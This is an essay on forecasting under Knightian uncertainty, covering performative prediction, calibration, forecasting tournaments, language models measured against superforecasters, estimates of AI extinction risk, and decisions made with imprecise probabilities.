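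They contrast this with biological evolution, which produces many different designs and keeps the ones that survive. For example, zebra mussels from Europe spread rapidly through the American Great Lakes, a habitat new to them. The comparison is biased in evolution's favor because it includes a species that flourished and leaves out the many that died in unfamiliar places. A ministry also can't build a thousand payment systems and keep the ones that survive. And evolution doesn't produce probabilities, so its successes are better evidence about how to survive surprises than about how to forecast them.

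Broad training is a serious reply to this criticism, because it leaves fewer cases unlike anything in a model's training data. Lehman and colleagues accept that vast and varied data, combined with large networks' ability to generalize, cover much of what people ask of language models. They also call the failures of current models a moving target. One of their examples is the ARC prize, a set of puzzles that, by their account, stumped language models "until recently". A language model trained on accounts of thousands of failed projects can suggest outcomes that a ministry's list omits, such as the court ban, but nobody can count the outcomes still missing.

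Another reply is that people can learn as they go, without listing outcomes or assigning them probabilities. *Online Discrete Optimization in Social Networks in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (Raginsky and Nedić, 2013) illustrates this with a traveler who repeatedly chooses among fixed routes while the traffic varies arbitrarily. After each trip she learns how busy every road was, and she favors the routes that have had the least traffic so far.

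Her regret is the traffic she has met minus the traffic she would have met on the single route that was best in hindsight. The average regret per trip shrinks in proportion to √(ln *N* ÷ *T*), where *N* is the number of routes and *T* is the number of trips, so a hundred times as many trips reduce it to a tenth.

This method works whatever causes the traffic, including causes nobody has thought of. But a driver needs many trips to learn from, the traffic must not react to her choices, and the best route in hindsight may still be a bad one. A city that hires contractors for a thousand road repairs could learn this way.

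Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, try to prove that no list of possible events can be complete. They assume that some event occurs that is so bad nobody can imagine a worse one, and that for every event that occurs, a worse one also occurs. It follows that something unimaginable occurs. The argument is valid, but it assumes an endless series of ever worse events, which anyone who doubts the conclusion is unlikely to accept. Past surprises are better evidence that such lists are incomplete.

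### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believe it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes performative prediction as a distribution shift caused by using a model.

Suppose 40% of a ministry's projects fail if left alone, and extra supervision halves this to 20%. Managers supervise every project with a published failure forecast of 30% or more. Any forecast of 30% or more therefore leads to a failure rate of 20%, and any lower forecast leads to 40%, so no published forecast can match the resulting failure rate.

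According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that correct public forecasts can still exist.

Their proofs hold when people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose managers supervise a share of projects equal to the forecast *p*, so that the failure rate is 0.4 − 0.2*p*. The forecast is right when *p* = 0.4 − 0.2*p*, which gives *p* = 1/3. If managers use a threshold instead, there may be no accurate forecast. For example, if they supervise projects only when the forecast is above 30%, the failure rate is 20% for forecasts above 30% and 40% for all others. Thresholds are common in practice. Perdomo mentions school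 counselors who give extra attention to students with a predicted probability below a fixed level.

He proves that a forecaster can get around even such a jump by randomizing. In the ministry's case, she could toss a coin for each project to decide between publishing 29.9% and 30%. On average, managers would then supervise half of the projects, and 30% of all the projects would fail. Anyone who treats 29.9% and 30% as the same number would find her calibrated.

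But her forecasts do not distinguish one project from another, and they help the ministry little. If she published 30% for every project, managers would supervise them all and only 20% would fail. Her forecast would be ten percentage points too high, yet its Brier score would be 0.17, better than the 0.21 she gets by tossing coins.

Perdomo gives a more extreme example, in which the event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. A forecaster who randomizes between 50% and a slightly higher number is calibrated but has an average squared error of about 0.25. Always forecasting 0% is one point too low, but gives an average squared error of 0.01.

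It is usually better to forecast what will happen both with and without intervention. A forecast of "a 40% chance of failure if unsupervised, 20% if supervised" is correct whatever the managers do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that such a forecast has a single right answer if publishing it affects the outcome only through the action taken. In its simplified Covid example, the forecast is that infections will rise if the government does nothing and will not rise if it acts. The government acts on the forecast and infections do not rise, as the forecast said they would not if it acted.

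The condition fails if the forecast has other effects. A published forecast of 40% might drive away the project's best engineers, and supervision would not bring them back. A forecast might also scare off lenders. Suppose 80% of projects fail without loans and 20% with them, and lenders withdraw if the forecast is 50% or more. Then 80% and 20% are both correct forecasts, and the forecaster's choice between them decides how many projects fail. Supervision creates the opposite problem, because a forecast that prompts it makes failure less likely. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) finds that, in a simple model with two groups of cases, forecasts are never self-fulfilling when acting on them always lowers the chance of the outcome.

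Conditional forecasts require data about causes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that using a predictive model is itself an intervention, and that ordinary records may not show what interventions do. Suppose 100 easy projects each have a 20% chance of failing, 100 hard ones each have a 60% chance, and supervision halves both. Managers supervise 90 of the hard projects and 10 of the easy ones. On average, 28 of the 100 supervised projects fail (27 hard and 1 easy), compared with 24 of the 100 unsupervised ones (6 hard and 18 easy). A model without data on difficulty would estimate that supervision raises the failure rate from 24% to 28%. More records of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

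The ministry could instead choose at random which projects to supervise. With 80 projects in each group, the difference between 40% and 20% would have a standard error of about seven points, so the effect would probably be clear. But few ministries have 160 comparable projects, and even fewer would agree to leave a random half unsupervised. A ministry could more easily compare projects with forecasts just below 30% to those just above, which should be nearly alike except for the supervision. That comparison shows how much supervision helps borderline projects, but the effect on the most troubled ones may be larger or smaller.

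### Calibration without knowledge

A long record of calibrated forecasts seems to show that the forecaster knows something about the events. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that it need not. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) describes the problem as a game of *T* rounds. In each round the forecaster names a probability, and at the same moment an adversary chooses whether the event happens. Her calibration error is

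the sum over every *p* she uses of | *m*(*p*) − *p* × *n*(*p*) |,

where *n*(*p*) is the number of times she named *p*, and *m*(*p*) is the number of those times that the event happened.

Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can keep the expected total error over *T* rounds to the order of *T*^(2/3), whatever the adversary does. The error per forecast then shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/3), so it is ten times smaller after a million rounds than after a thousand.

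She has to randomize to achieve this. An adversary who knew her next forecast could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so she would be off by at least 50 points every time. If she chooses at random between 49% and 51%, he has to decide without knowing whether her forecast will be above or below 50%.

Perdomo and Recht explain defensive forecasting, an approach that Vovk and others introduced in 2005 and that uses only the record of past forecasts and outcomes. In its simplest form, a forecaster tries only to make her average forecast match the overall failure rate. She forecasts 0% for the first project, then 100% after each failure and 0% after each success. If 30 of 120 projects fail, her average forecast is 24% or 25%, although each forecast after the first just repeats the last result.

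To be calibrated at each level, she keeps track of her past errors and looks for a number at which they balance. If projects she gave about 30% failed too often, and those she gave about 40% failed too rarely, she picks a number in between. She then rounds it at random to a value on a fixed grid. For instance, she rounds 32% to 30% three times in five and to 35% otherwise. She doesn't need to know anything about the project to do this. Perdomo and Recht conclude that calibration lets people read forecasts as frequencies, but otherwise "doesn't mean much".

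Mathematicians are still reducing the exponent of 2/3 in the calibration error bound. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) is one of the papers that lower it. A smaller exponent would eventually let a forecaster who knows nothing look well calibrated after a shorter record.

Calibration still has some value as evidence. The bookkeeping works only if the forecaster learns each result before she makes the next forecast, and large projects take years to finish. If a supplier hands over 200 sealed forecasts before any of the projects ends, it cannot use earlier errors to adjust later forecasts, so good calibration at several different probability levels would be hard to achieve without knowledge. Poor calibration over a long record is evidence against a forecaster in any case.

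It also helps to check whether the forecasts separate safe projects from risky ones. Someone who gives all 120 hospital computer projects a 25% chance of cancellation is perfectly calibrated if 30 are canceled. Someone who gives 80 of them a 10% chance and the other 40 a 55% chance is also perfectly calibrated if 8 of the first group and 22 of the second are canceled. The second forecaster has a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for the first, and lower scores are better.

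Defensive forecasting can also secure a good Brier score if at least one available expert forecasts well. Perdomo and Recht give a method whose Brier score is at most ln(*N*)/(2*T*) worse than that of the best of *N* experts over *T* forecasts, whatever the outcomes. With ten experts and 100 projects, the gap is at most 0.012. But if all ten experts forecast poorly, scoring nearly as well as the best of them is of little use.

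### How predictable are people?

When even good methods predict poorly, the outcome may be random, or the models may lack the right information. The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known attempt to measure how predictable people's lives are. Matthew Salganik and colleagues published its results in 2020. The challenge used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000.

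The organizers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also supplied six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. The researchers had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

160 teams submitted predictions. The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly more accurate than a simple statistical model with four inputs chosen by an expert.

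In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) argue that such results cannot show where the limit of prediction lies. They attribute the gap between a forecast and the true outcome to an imperfect model, errors in measuring the outcome, inputs that researchers measured badly or not at all, and true randomness, which nobody can observe separately. They add that newer work with administrative records and children's essays is beginning to reach high accuracy.

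They are right that a low score does not prove randomness. But their argument gives no reason to expect better forecasts, since anyone can blame any failed forecast on facts that nobody measured. The poor results of 160 teams are good evidence of how well those methods could predict from those data. A ministry that has to decide this year is similarly limited to the facts it has or can obtain in time.

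### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Yan and Rahal call the error from inherent randomness *aleatoric* and the error from lack of knowledge *epistemic*. In practice, how much of the error looks aleatoric depends on what information the forecaster has. Suppose half of all contractors are close to bankruptcy, and 45% of their projects fail, compared with 5% of other contractors' projects. A model with no information about the contractors' finances can do no better than forecast 25% for every project, which gives a Brier score of 0.19 however many projects it learns from. Adding the contractors' accounts as an input could lower the score to 0.15.

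Researchers often estimate the two kinds of uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. If *p* is the average of their forecasts, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = the average of each model's own *p*(1 − *p*) + the variance of the forecasts.

When several models forecast the probability p that a project will fail, the total variance of the outcome can be split into two parts. The average of p(1 − p) across the models counts as aleatoric, and the variance of p between them counts as epistemic. If two models both forecast 30%, the total is 0.21, all of it aleatoric. If one forecasts 10% and the other 50%, their average is still 30% and the total is still 0.21, but 0.04 of it is epistemic. The split therefore captures the difference between a sure 30% and an unsure one, which Savage regretted that his theory could not express.

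Estimating epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between models misses any error that the models share. Models trained on the same old projects may all forecast a 30% chance of failure for a plant unlike any of those projects. They will all give zero probability to an outcome missing from their list of possible outcomes, and none will allow for managers who react to the forecast. Because the models agree, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero. Yan and Rahal's formula also assumes that new projects come from the same distribution as the old ones.

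*Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) identifies Knight's uncertainty with not knowing which probability law governs the outcome. A player at a fair roulette wheel knows the chances. If she must first choose among ten doors, each leading to a wheel with different chances, she does not know which wheel she will play. But if she knows the chances on each wheel and picks a door by lot, she can average them, so she still faces risk in Knight's sense. She faces Knightian uncertainty only if she has no sound basis for weighting the doors. Uncertainty that is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, may therefore be measurable or not.

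It can also be impossible to tell how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. An official who wonders whether the next transport minister will cancel a railway can learn something from party manifestos and past votes. But the minister may not have made up her mind, and nobody knows how well any facts available today could predict her decision.

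## Do accurate forecasts of one-off events refute Knight?

Forecasting tournaments provide the main empirical challenge to Knight. Entrants assign probabilities to questions like whether the next transport minister will cancel a railway, where there is no group of similar ministers to count. Knight thought it meaningless to speak of an objective probability that such a judgment is correct, yet some entrants score far better than chance year after year. The best AI systems now do about as well as the best people in these tournaments.

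### The Good Judgment Project

Tournaments usually rank forecasters by the Brier score, which averages their squared errors and runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a minister will resign by June and a 30% chance that a court will halt a dam by December. The minister resigns and the court does not act. Her squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so her Brier score is 0.065. Someone who says 50% both times scores 0.25. She expects the best score if she states the probabilities she actually believes, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

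From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether a country would leave the euro. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. They randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone or in groups, with or without a course in probability. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that the course took about an hour and improved accuracy by roughly 10%. After two years the project was so far ahead that IARPA dropped the other teams.

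Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams. About 70% of them kept that rank the following year. If the ranking had been pure luck, only about 2% would have kept it.

Most of the questions closed within a year. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, though superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers looking 100 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier 20-year study of political experts, accuracy fell toward chance as the horizon approached about five years.

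Questions about short periods are also easier because less changes. If a railway has a 20% chance of cancellation over ten years, spread evenly, its chance in any one month is about 0.2%. Someone who always answers "no" to the monthly question will have a Brier score of about 0.002 without knowing anything about railways. Brier scores are therefore informative mainly for comparing forecasters on the same questions, or on questions of similar difficulty.

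### From next year to 2100

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to extend forecasting to much longer horizons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022. They forecast the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, in some cases up to 2100.

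Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 now, so the organizers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The method assumes that careful people who try hard to find the right answer will reach similar forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that it has worked in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works where evidence is scarce, because participants can score well just by staying close to a number that everyone has seen.

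The AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Few people changed their minds after months of argument, even with prizes for persuading others.

The organizers hoped to learn whether people who are accurate on near-term questions tend to hold particular views about the distant future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by mid-2025 they had outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. If the superforecasters had been clearly more accurate, there would be some reason to prefer their 0.38% to the experts' 3%, but the actual result gives no reason to prefer either.

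Even a clear win would have been weak evidence, since it would have covered less than three years of a 78-year forecast. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

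### Language models against expert forecasters

*Foresight Arena* (2026) traces how quickly language models have improved at forecasting. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park found that GPT-4 did not significantly outperform assigning 50% to every question. A year later, Halawi and colleagues came close to the accuracy of a human crowd by letting a model search the news before it answered.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares models' forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. As Epoch AI explains, its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot have been in the models' training data. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from databases of, for example, share prices and economic statistics. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, so they are closer to the cases Knight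 had in mind.

Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 in an early round, compared with 0.121 for the public and about 0.122 for the best models. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute later put the gap between superforecasters and the best model at 0.017. A forecaster who is 13 percentage points off on every question would on average score about that much worse than one who states the true chances. The institute extrapolated that models would close the gap in November 2026.

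On April 20, 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI system by 70.9 to 67.9 on an index where higher is better, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models that search for recent information and break each question into smaller ones. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, though only slightly.

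The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professionals on the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals lead significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
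| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The best human forecasters still have an edge over individual bots in this series, where four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to all, a bot ranked first on August 20, 2026, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

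### Old baselines, market prices and leaked answers

ForecastBench last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and they answered none of the same questions as the latest models. The institute therefore has to adjust the scores for the estimated difficulty of each set of questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself says that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The Metaculus series avoids this problem because both teams answer the same questions at the same time, and its results also suggest near parity.

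The market questions have a different fault. Forecasters receive the current market price with each question, so they can score well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) examined all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 11. Among those with enough finished questions, 442 scored worse than the price. None reliably beat it after an adjustment for the number of tests. Without that adjustment, about 26 in 527 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. The Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to reliably beating the price.

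This makes the market questions weaker evidence of skill, both for AI and for the superforecasters. It does not support Knight's view, because the market price is itself a probability for a one-off event, and it was accurate enough that hardly anyone could improve on it.

Leaked answers are a more serious problem in backtests, where researchers ask a model about events that are already over. Even if the model's training ended before the event, its search tool may find a page updated afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis from Metaculus, casts doubt on claims that models match top forecasters when those claims rest on backtests.

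### Should a forecaster sometimes decline?

A careful forecaster might refuse to give a number when a question has no base rate, but the Brier score has no way to record a refusal. Someone who knows nothing can always answer 50% and score 0.25.

Letting forecasters decline questions for a fixed penalty would not solve this. A forecaster with a credence of *p* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). If the penalty is 0.20, she should decline whenever her credence is between about 28% and 72%. She would decline a question on which thousands of past cases support 50%, but answer one on which her 5% is only a hunch. A model's Brier score therefore does not show whether the model can distinguish a well-founded probability from a baseless one.

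Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested the related question of whether longer reasoning helps language models when the reliability of the evidence is unknown. His benchmark includes forecasts of non-recurring events, invented scenarios and moral dilemmas. He randomly varied reasoning length in seven models and collected 7,875 responses. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26) but caused no such drop on matched questions with definite answers.

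The effect was clear in mid-sized models, weaker in the two most advanced ones, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. "Accuracy" is also hard to define for a moral dilemma with no settled answer. The study is a reason to doubt that more reasoning can make up for missing evidence, but we can learn little from it about systems like Cassi's, which search for new evidence as they work.

### Grouping the forecasts of one person

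Knight allowed for successful forecasts of one-off events. He held that people can determine how far to trust an estimate only "by the tabulation of instances", and that this turns the estimate into a statistical probability. When a project, such as a factory extension, has too few similar cases to tabulate, the instances can be one person's judgments about many different things.

Tournament organizers do this. They also group a person's forecasts by confidence, for instance by collecting every event to which she gave a 10% chance. Knight considered grouping hunches by strength too, but dropped the idea because he feared it would produce "a catalogue of superstitions".

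Suppose a forecaster has given a 10% chance to 100 unrelated political events, and 12 of them happened. Allowing two standard errors either way, events that she puts at 10% happen between about 6% and 18% of the time. That range has a statistical basis when she gives a 10% chance that the next minister will cancel the railway, even though nobody has a record of similar ministers. As the discussion of calibration showed, a forecaster can achieve such a record just by adjusting her forecasts to fit her past results, so it is stronger evidence if she has also outscored others on the same questions.

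The results of forecasting tournaments refute Knight's claim that it is meaningless to speak of an objective probability that a judgment is correct, and his doubt that anyone could put an assessment of a person's judgment into statistical form. But they support his more basic idea that measuring a chance requires a group of similar cases. In tournaments, those cases are forecasts rather than projects, and someone still has to decide whether a new forecast is similar enough to the old ones. Knight recognized this, and wrote that people rate a person's judgment within "a more or less defined field of prediction".

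### When does a good record carry over?

Forecasts of AI progress are a useful test because the questions are clear and the horizons short, although the field is unlike politics. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them.

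Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a pattern of such misses over 18 months, and superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Most forecasters expected AI systems to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but the systems could do so by April. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, but the best score in September was already 94%.

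These misses are not independent. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, and that if it did, anyone who had assumed a slowdown would be wrong on every related question. A dozen misses may therefore reflect little more than one mistake. This is still a problem for someone relying on such forecasts, because a hundred forecasts that share an assumption can all fail together.

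Skill can also fail to carry over in the other direction. Nardo (2026) observes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some people have predicted AI's technical progress very well by extending trends on a graph. In the best-known example, the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, most of the technical predictions held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

The accuracy of a forecast can depend as much on the form of the question as on its subject. For example, a ministry may ask a conditional question, such as how likely a project is to fail if the ministry replaces the contractor. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought that the systems had improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters.

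Even a correct conditional forecast may not show the effect of replacing the contractor, just as the failure rate of supervised projects did not show the effect of supervision. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI systems can separate cause from coincidence. Unlike a ministry building a railway, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

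Organizers also need questions with indisputable answers, so they often replace a vague question with a precise one that matters less. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the chance at 96%, but the small print defines a match by performance in graduate exams. Similarly, "Will the new hospital system succeed?" might become "Will 80% of hospitals have installed it by 2030?" A correct forecast of that would not show whether doctors find the system useful.

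Long horizons are harder to deal with than vague wording. Knight thought a working life was too short to supply many cases of one person's judgment. A language model can answer thousands of questions in a day, which solves that problem for questions about next month. But researchers still have to wait ten years to check its answers to ten-year questions, and by then the model will be obsolete.

A ministry has good reason to use a proven forecaster's probability that a contractor will go bankrupt within six months. If the same forecaster gives a fusion plant a 15% chance of costing three times its budget by 2040, her record is much weaker support for that estimate.

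### How likely is AI to cause human extinction?

The dispute over AI catastrophe is an extreme case because the event is distant and unprecedented, and no one could score the forecasts if it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on its probability. In their view, a forecaster can convince a skeptic by counting similar cases, by calculating from a reliable theory, or by citing her own judgment. These three methods nearly match Knight's categories of statistical probabilities, *a priori* probabilities and estimates.

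They find no similar cases to count. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and past accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also find no reliable theory, and contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe.

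Forecasters must then rely on judgment, and their judgments vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it too close to zero to be visible on the published graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't settle the matter, because consistently overestimating rare events hardly affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion events to show reliably that the forecaster without the 1% floor has the better Brier score.

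That figure depends heavily on the setup. Suppose both forecast the same events, and the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.01² ÷ 3, or about 0.00003 per event, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.0006. She would come out ahead 95% of the time after about 800 events. Overestimation can therefore be detected where there are hundreds of comparable rare events, as there are for yearly dam failures. No such group exists for extinction by AI, so the argument rests more on the missing reference class than on the mathematics of scoring.

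They suspect that the published probabilities are too high because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, though Todd found errors in the other direction, with most forecasters underestimating how fast AI would improve. But forecasters can make that error without underestimating how likely AI is to kill everyone, so neither point establishes whether the published probabilities are too high or too low.

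One reader of the essay objected, fairly, that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor have little basis for their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They could answer that a government needs stronger grounds for restricting people than for leaving them alone, and they do argue that the state must be able to justify its restrictions to the people they burden. But that is a political principle about who has to prove what, and someone who thinks the danger is large may reject it.

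*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable for their predictions of AI progress and complements scenarios and qualitative predictions. Accountability is a benefit for questions that resolve within a few years, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to penalize a forecaster who said 0.01%. Stating a probability of extinction still has some use, because "3%" and "0.38%" reveal a disagreement that "a serious risk" would hide.

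### What "90%" leaves out

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how people state forecasts. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023) distinguishes inside view norms, under which people report what their model of the world implies, from Knightian norms, under which they first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that they cannot identify. Ngo uses "Knightian" for something closer to radical uncertainty. In one of his examples, a person in about 1820 cannot correctly guess which science will be moving fastest in 2023, because computer science does not exist yet.

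Suppose a researcher says there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone, by which she means that her model contains few ways for humanity to survive. A listener who assumes she has already allowed for unknown gaps in her model will think she is claiming impossible foresight. They will then argue about whether anyone can predict the future instead of discussing her reasons. Ngo advises her to say that she sees very few plausible paths to survival, or to state that she has not adjusted the 90% for gaps in her model.

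The effect of the allowance depends on what she would believe without the model. If she gives the model a 60% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 5%, her overall credence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%. If she would otherwise put it at 50%, the total is 74%. Several commenters similarly argued against Ngo that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only to someone with other grounds for optimism.

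Ngo suggests basing the allowance on the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how many successful predictions it has made. This is sensible, but it relies on track records, which are thin for unprecedented events. Another commenter thought that much of the dispute came from real disagreement about how to reason about new technologies, not from misunderstanding. Ngo's advice would help people discover that disagreement sooner.

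### Scenarios for underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce better estimates for AI catastrophes. One team writes detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The teams repeat this regularly. Because they are separate, the people who write a frightening scenario do not also judge its likelihood.

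The proposal builds on an existing exercise. In 2024, the US government's terrorism insurance program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of cesium and the direction of the wind.

In the simplest version of their model, the total loss up to time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*),

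where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes times the average loss. Suppose the only kind on record happens once in ten years and costs $1 billion, which makes $100 million a year. The scenario team then describes two disasters that have never happened. The underwriters give one a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and a cost of $100 billion, and the other a chance of 1 in 2,000 and a cost of $1 trillion. These add $200 million and $500 million, so the expected loss rises to $800 million a year.

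Leaving out the two imagined disasters would treat their probabilities as zero, which is surely wrong. But seven-eighths of the new total comes from those two probabilities, which are estimates in Knight's sense. If the underwriters set them ten times too high, the total falls to $170 million. Carpenter and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, their process improves on the historical record. They accept that it can't remove the deeper uncertainty about what might happen.

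Underwriters' preference for detailed scenarios can also lead them to overestimate risk. Details help them estimate the damage, but each one makes the scenario less likely. If a disaster needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%, but a vivid account of the steps may make it seem much more likely.

The terrorism exercise is also weaker support for the proposal than it looks, because insurers were asked how much they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely that was. They can calculate the losses from the buildings and workers they cover near that corner in Atlanta, but they have no comparable records for calculating the chance that someone will plant the bomb.

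## How can one decide when no single probability is warranted?

A government that cannot calculate the chance of a radioactive bomb in Atlanta still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one. Similarly, a ministry has to decide whether to build a computer system even if nobody can soundly estimate the probability that it will fail. The ministry can base its decision on a range of probabilities, or it can change the project so that less depends on the forecast.

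### A range instead of a number

Suppose a new payments system will fail if its contractor goes bankrupt, if its software cannot handle the load, or if parliament rewrites the benefit rules. The ministry estimates from good records that the chances of these are 20%, 20% and 10%, but it does not know how the three events are related. If they coincide as often as possible, the chance of at least one is 20%. If no two occur together, it is 50%. An official could assume they are independent and calculate 42%, but she has no evidence for that assumption.

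The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives unknown relations like these as one reason for using imprecise probability, which represents a belief by a set of probabilities instead of one. The evidence allows each probability in the set, and each one gives an expected value for every option. The lowest of these values is the option's lower expected value, and the highest is its upper expected value.

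In the betting terms Cuzzolin uses, the lower value is the most a person would pay for a ticket and the upper value is the least she would sell it for. If a ticket pays $100 when the system fails, the official would buy it for up to $20 and sell it for $50 or more.

Now suppose the ministry has three options. A full build gains $100 million if the system works and loses $120 million if it fails. A pilot in one region gains $30 million or loses $5 million, with the same chance of failure. Doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the chance of failure is *p*, the expected value in millions of dollars is

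100(1 − *p*) − 120*p* = 100 − 220*p* for the full build, and

30(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 30 − 35*p* for the pilot.

| Option | Expected value at 20% | At 35% | At 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full build | 56 | 23 | −10 | 22.5 |
| Pilot | 23 | 17.75 | 12.5 | 33 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

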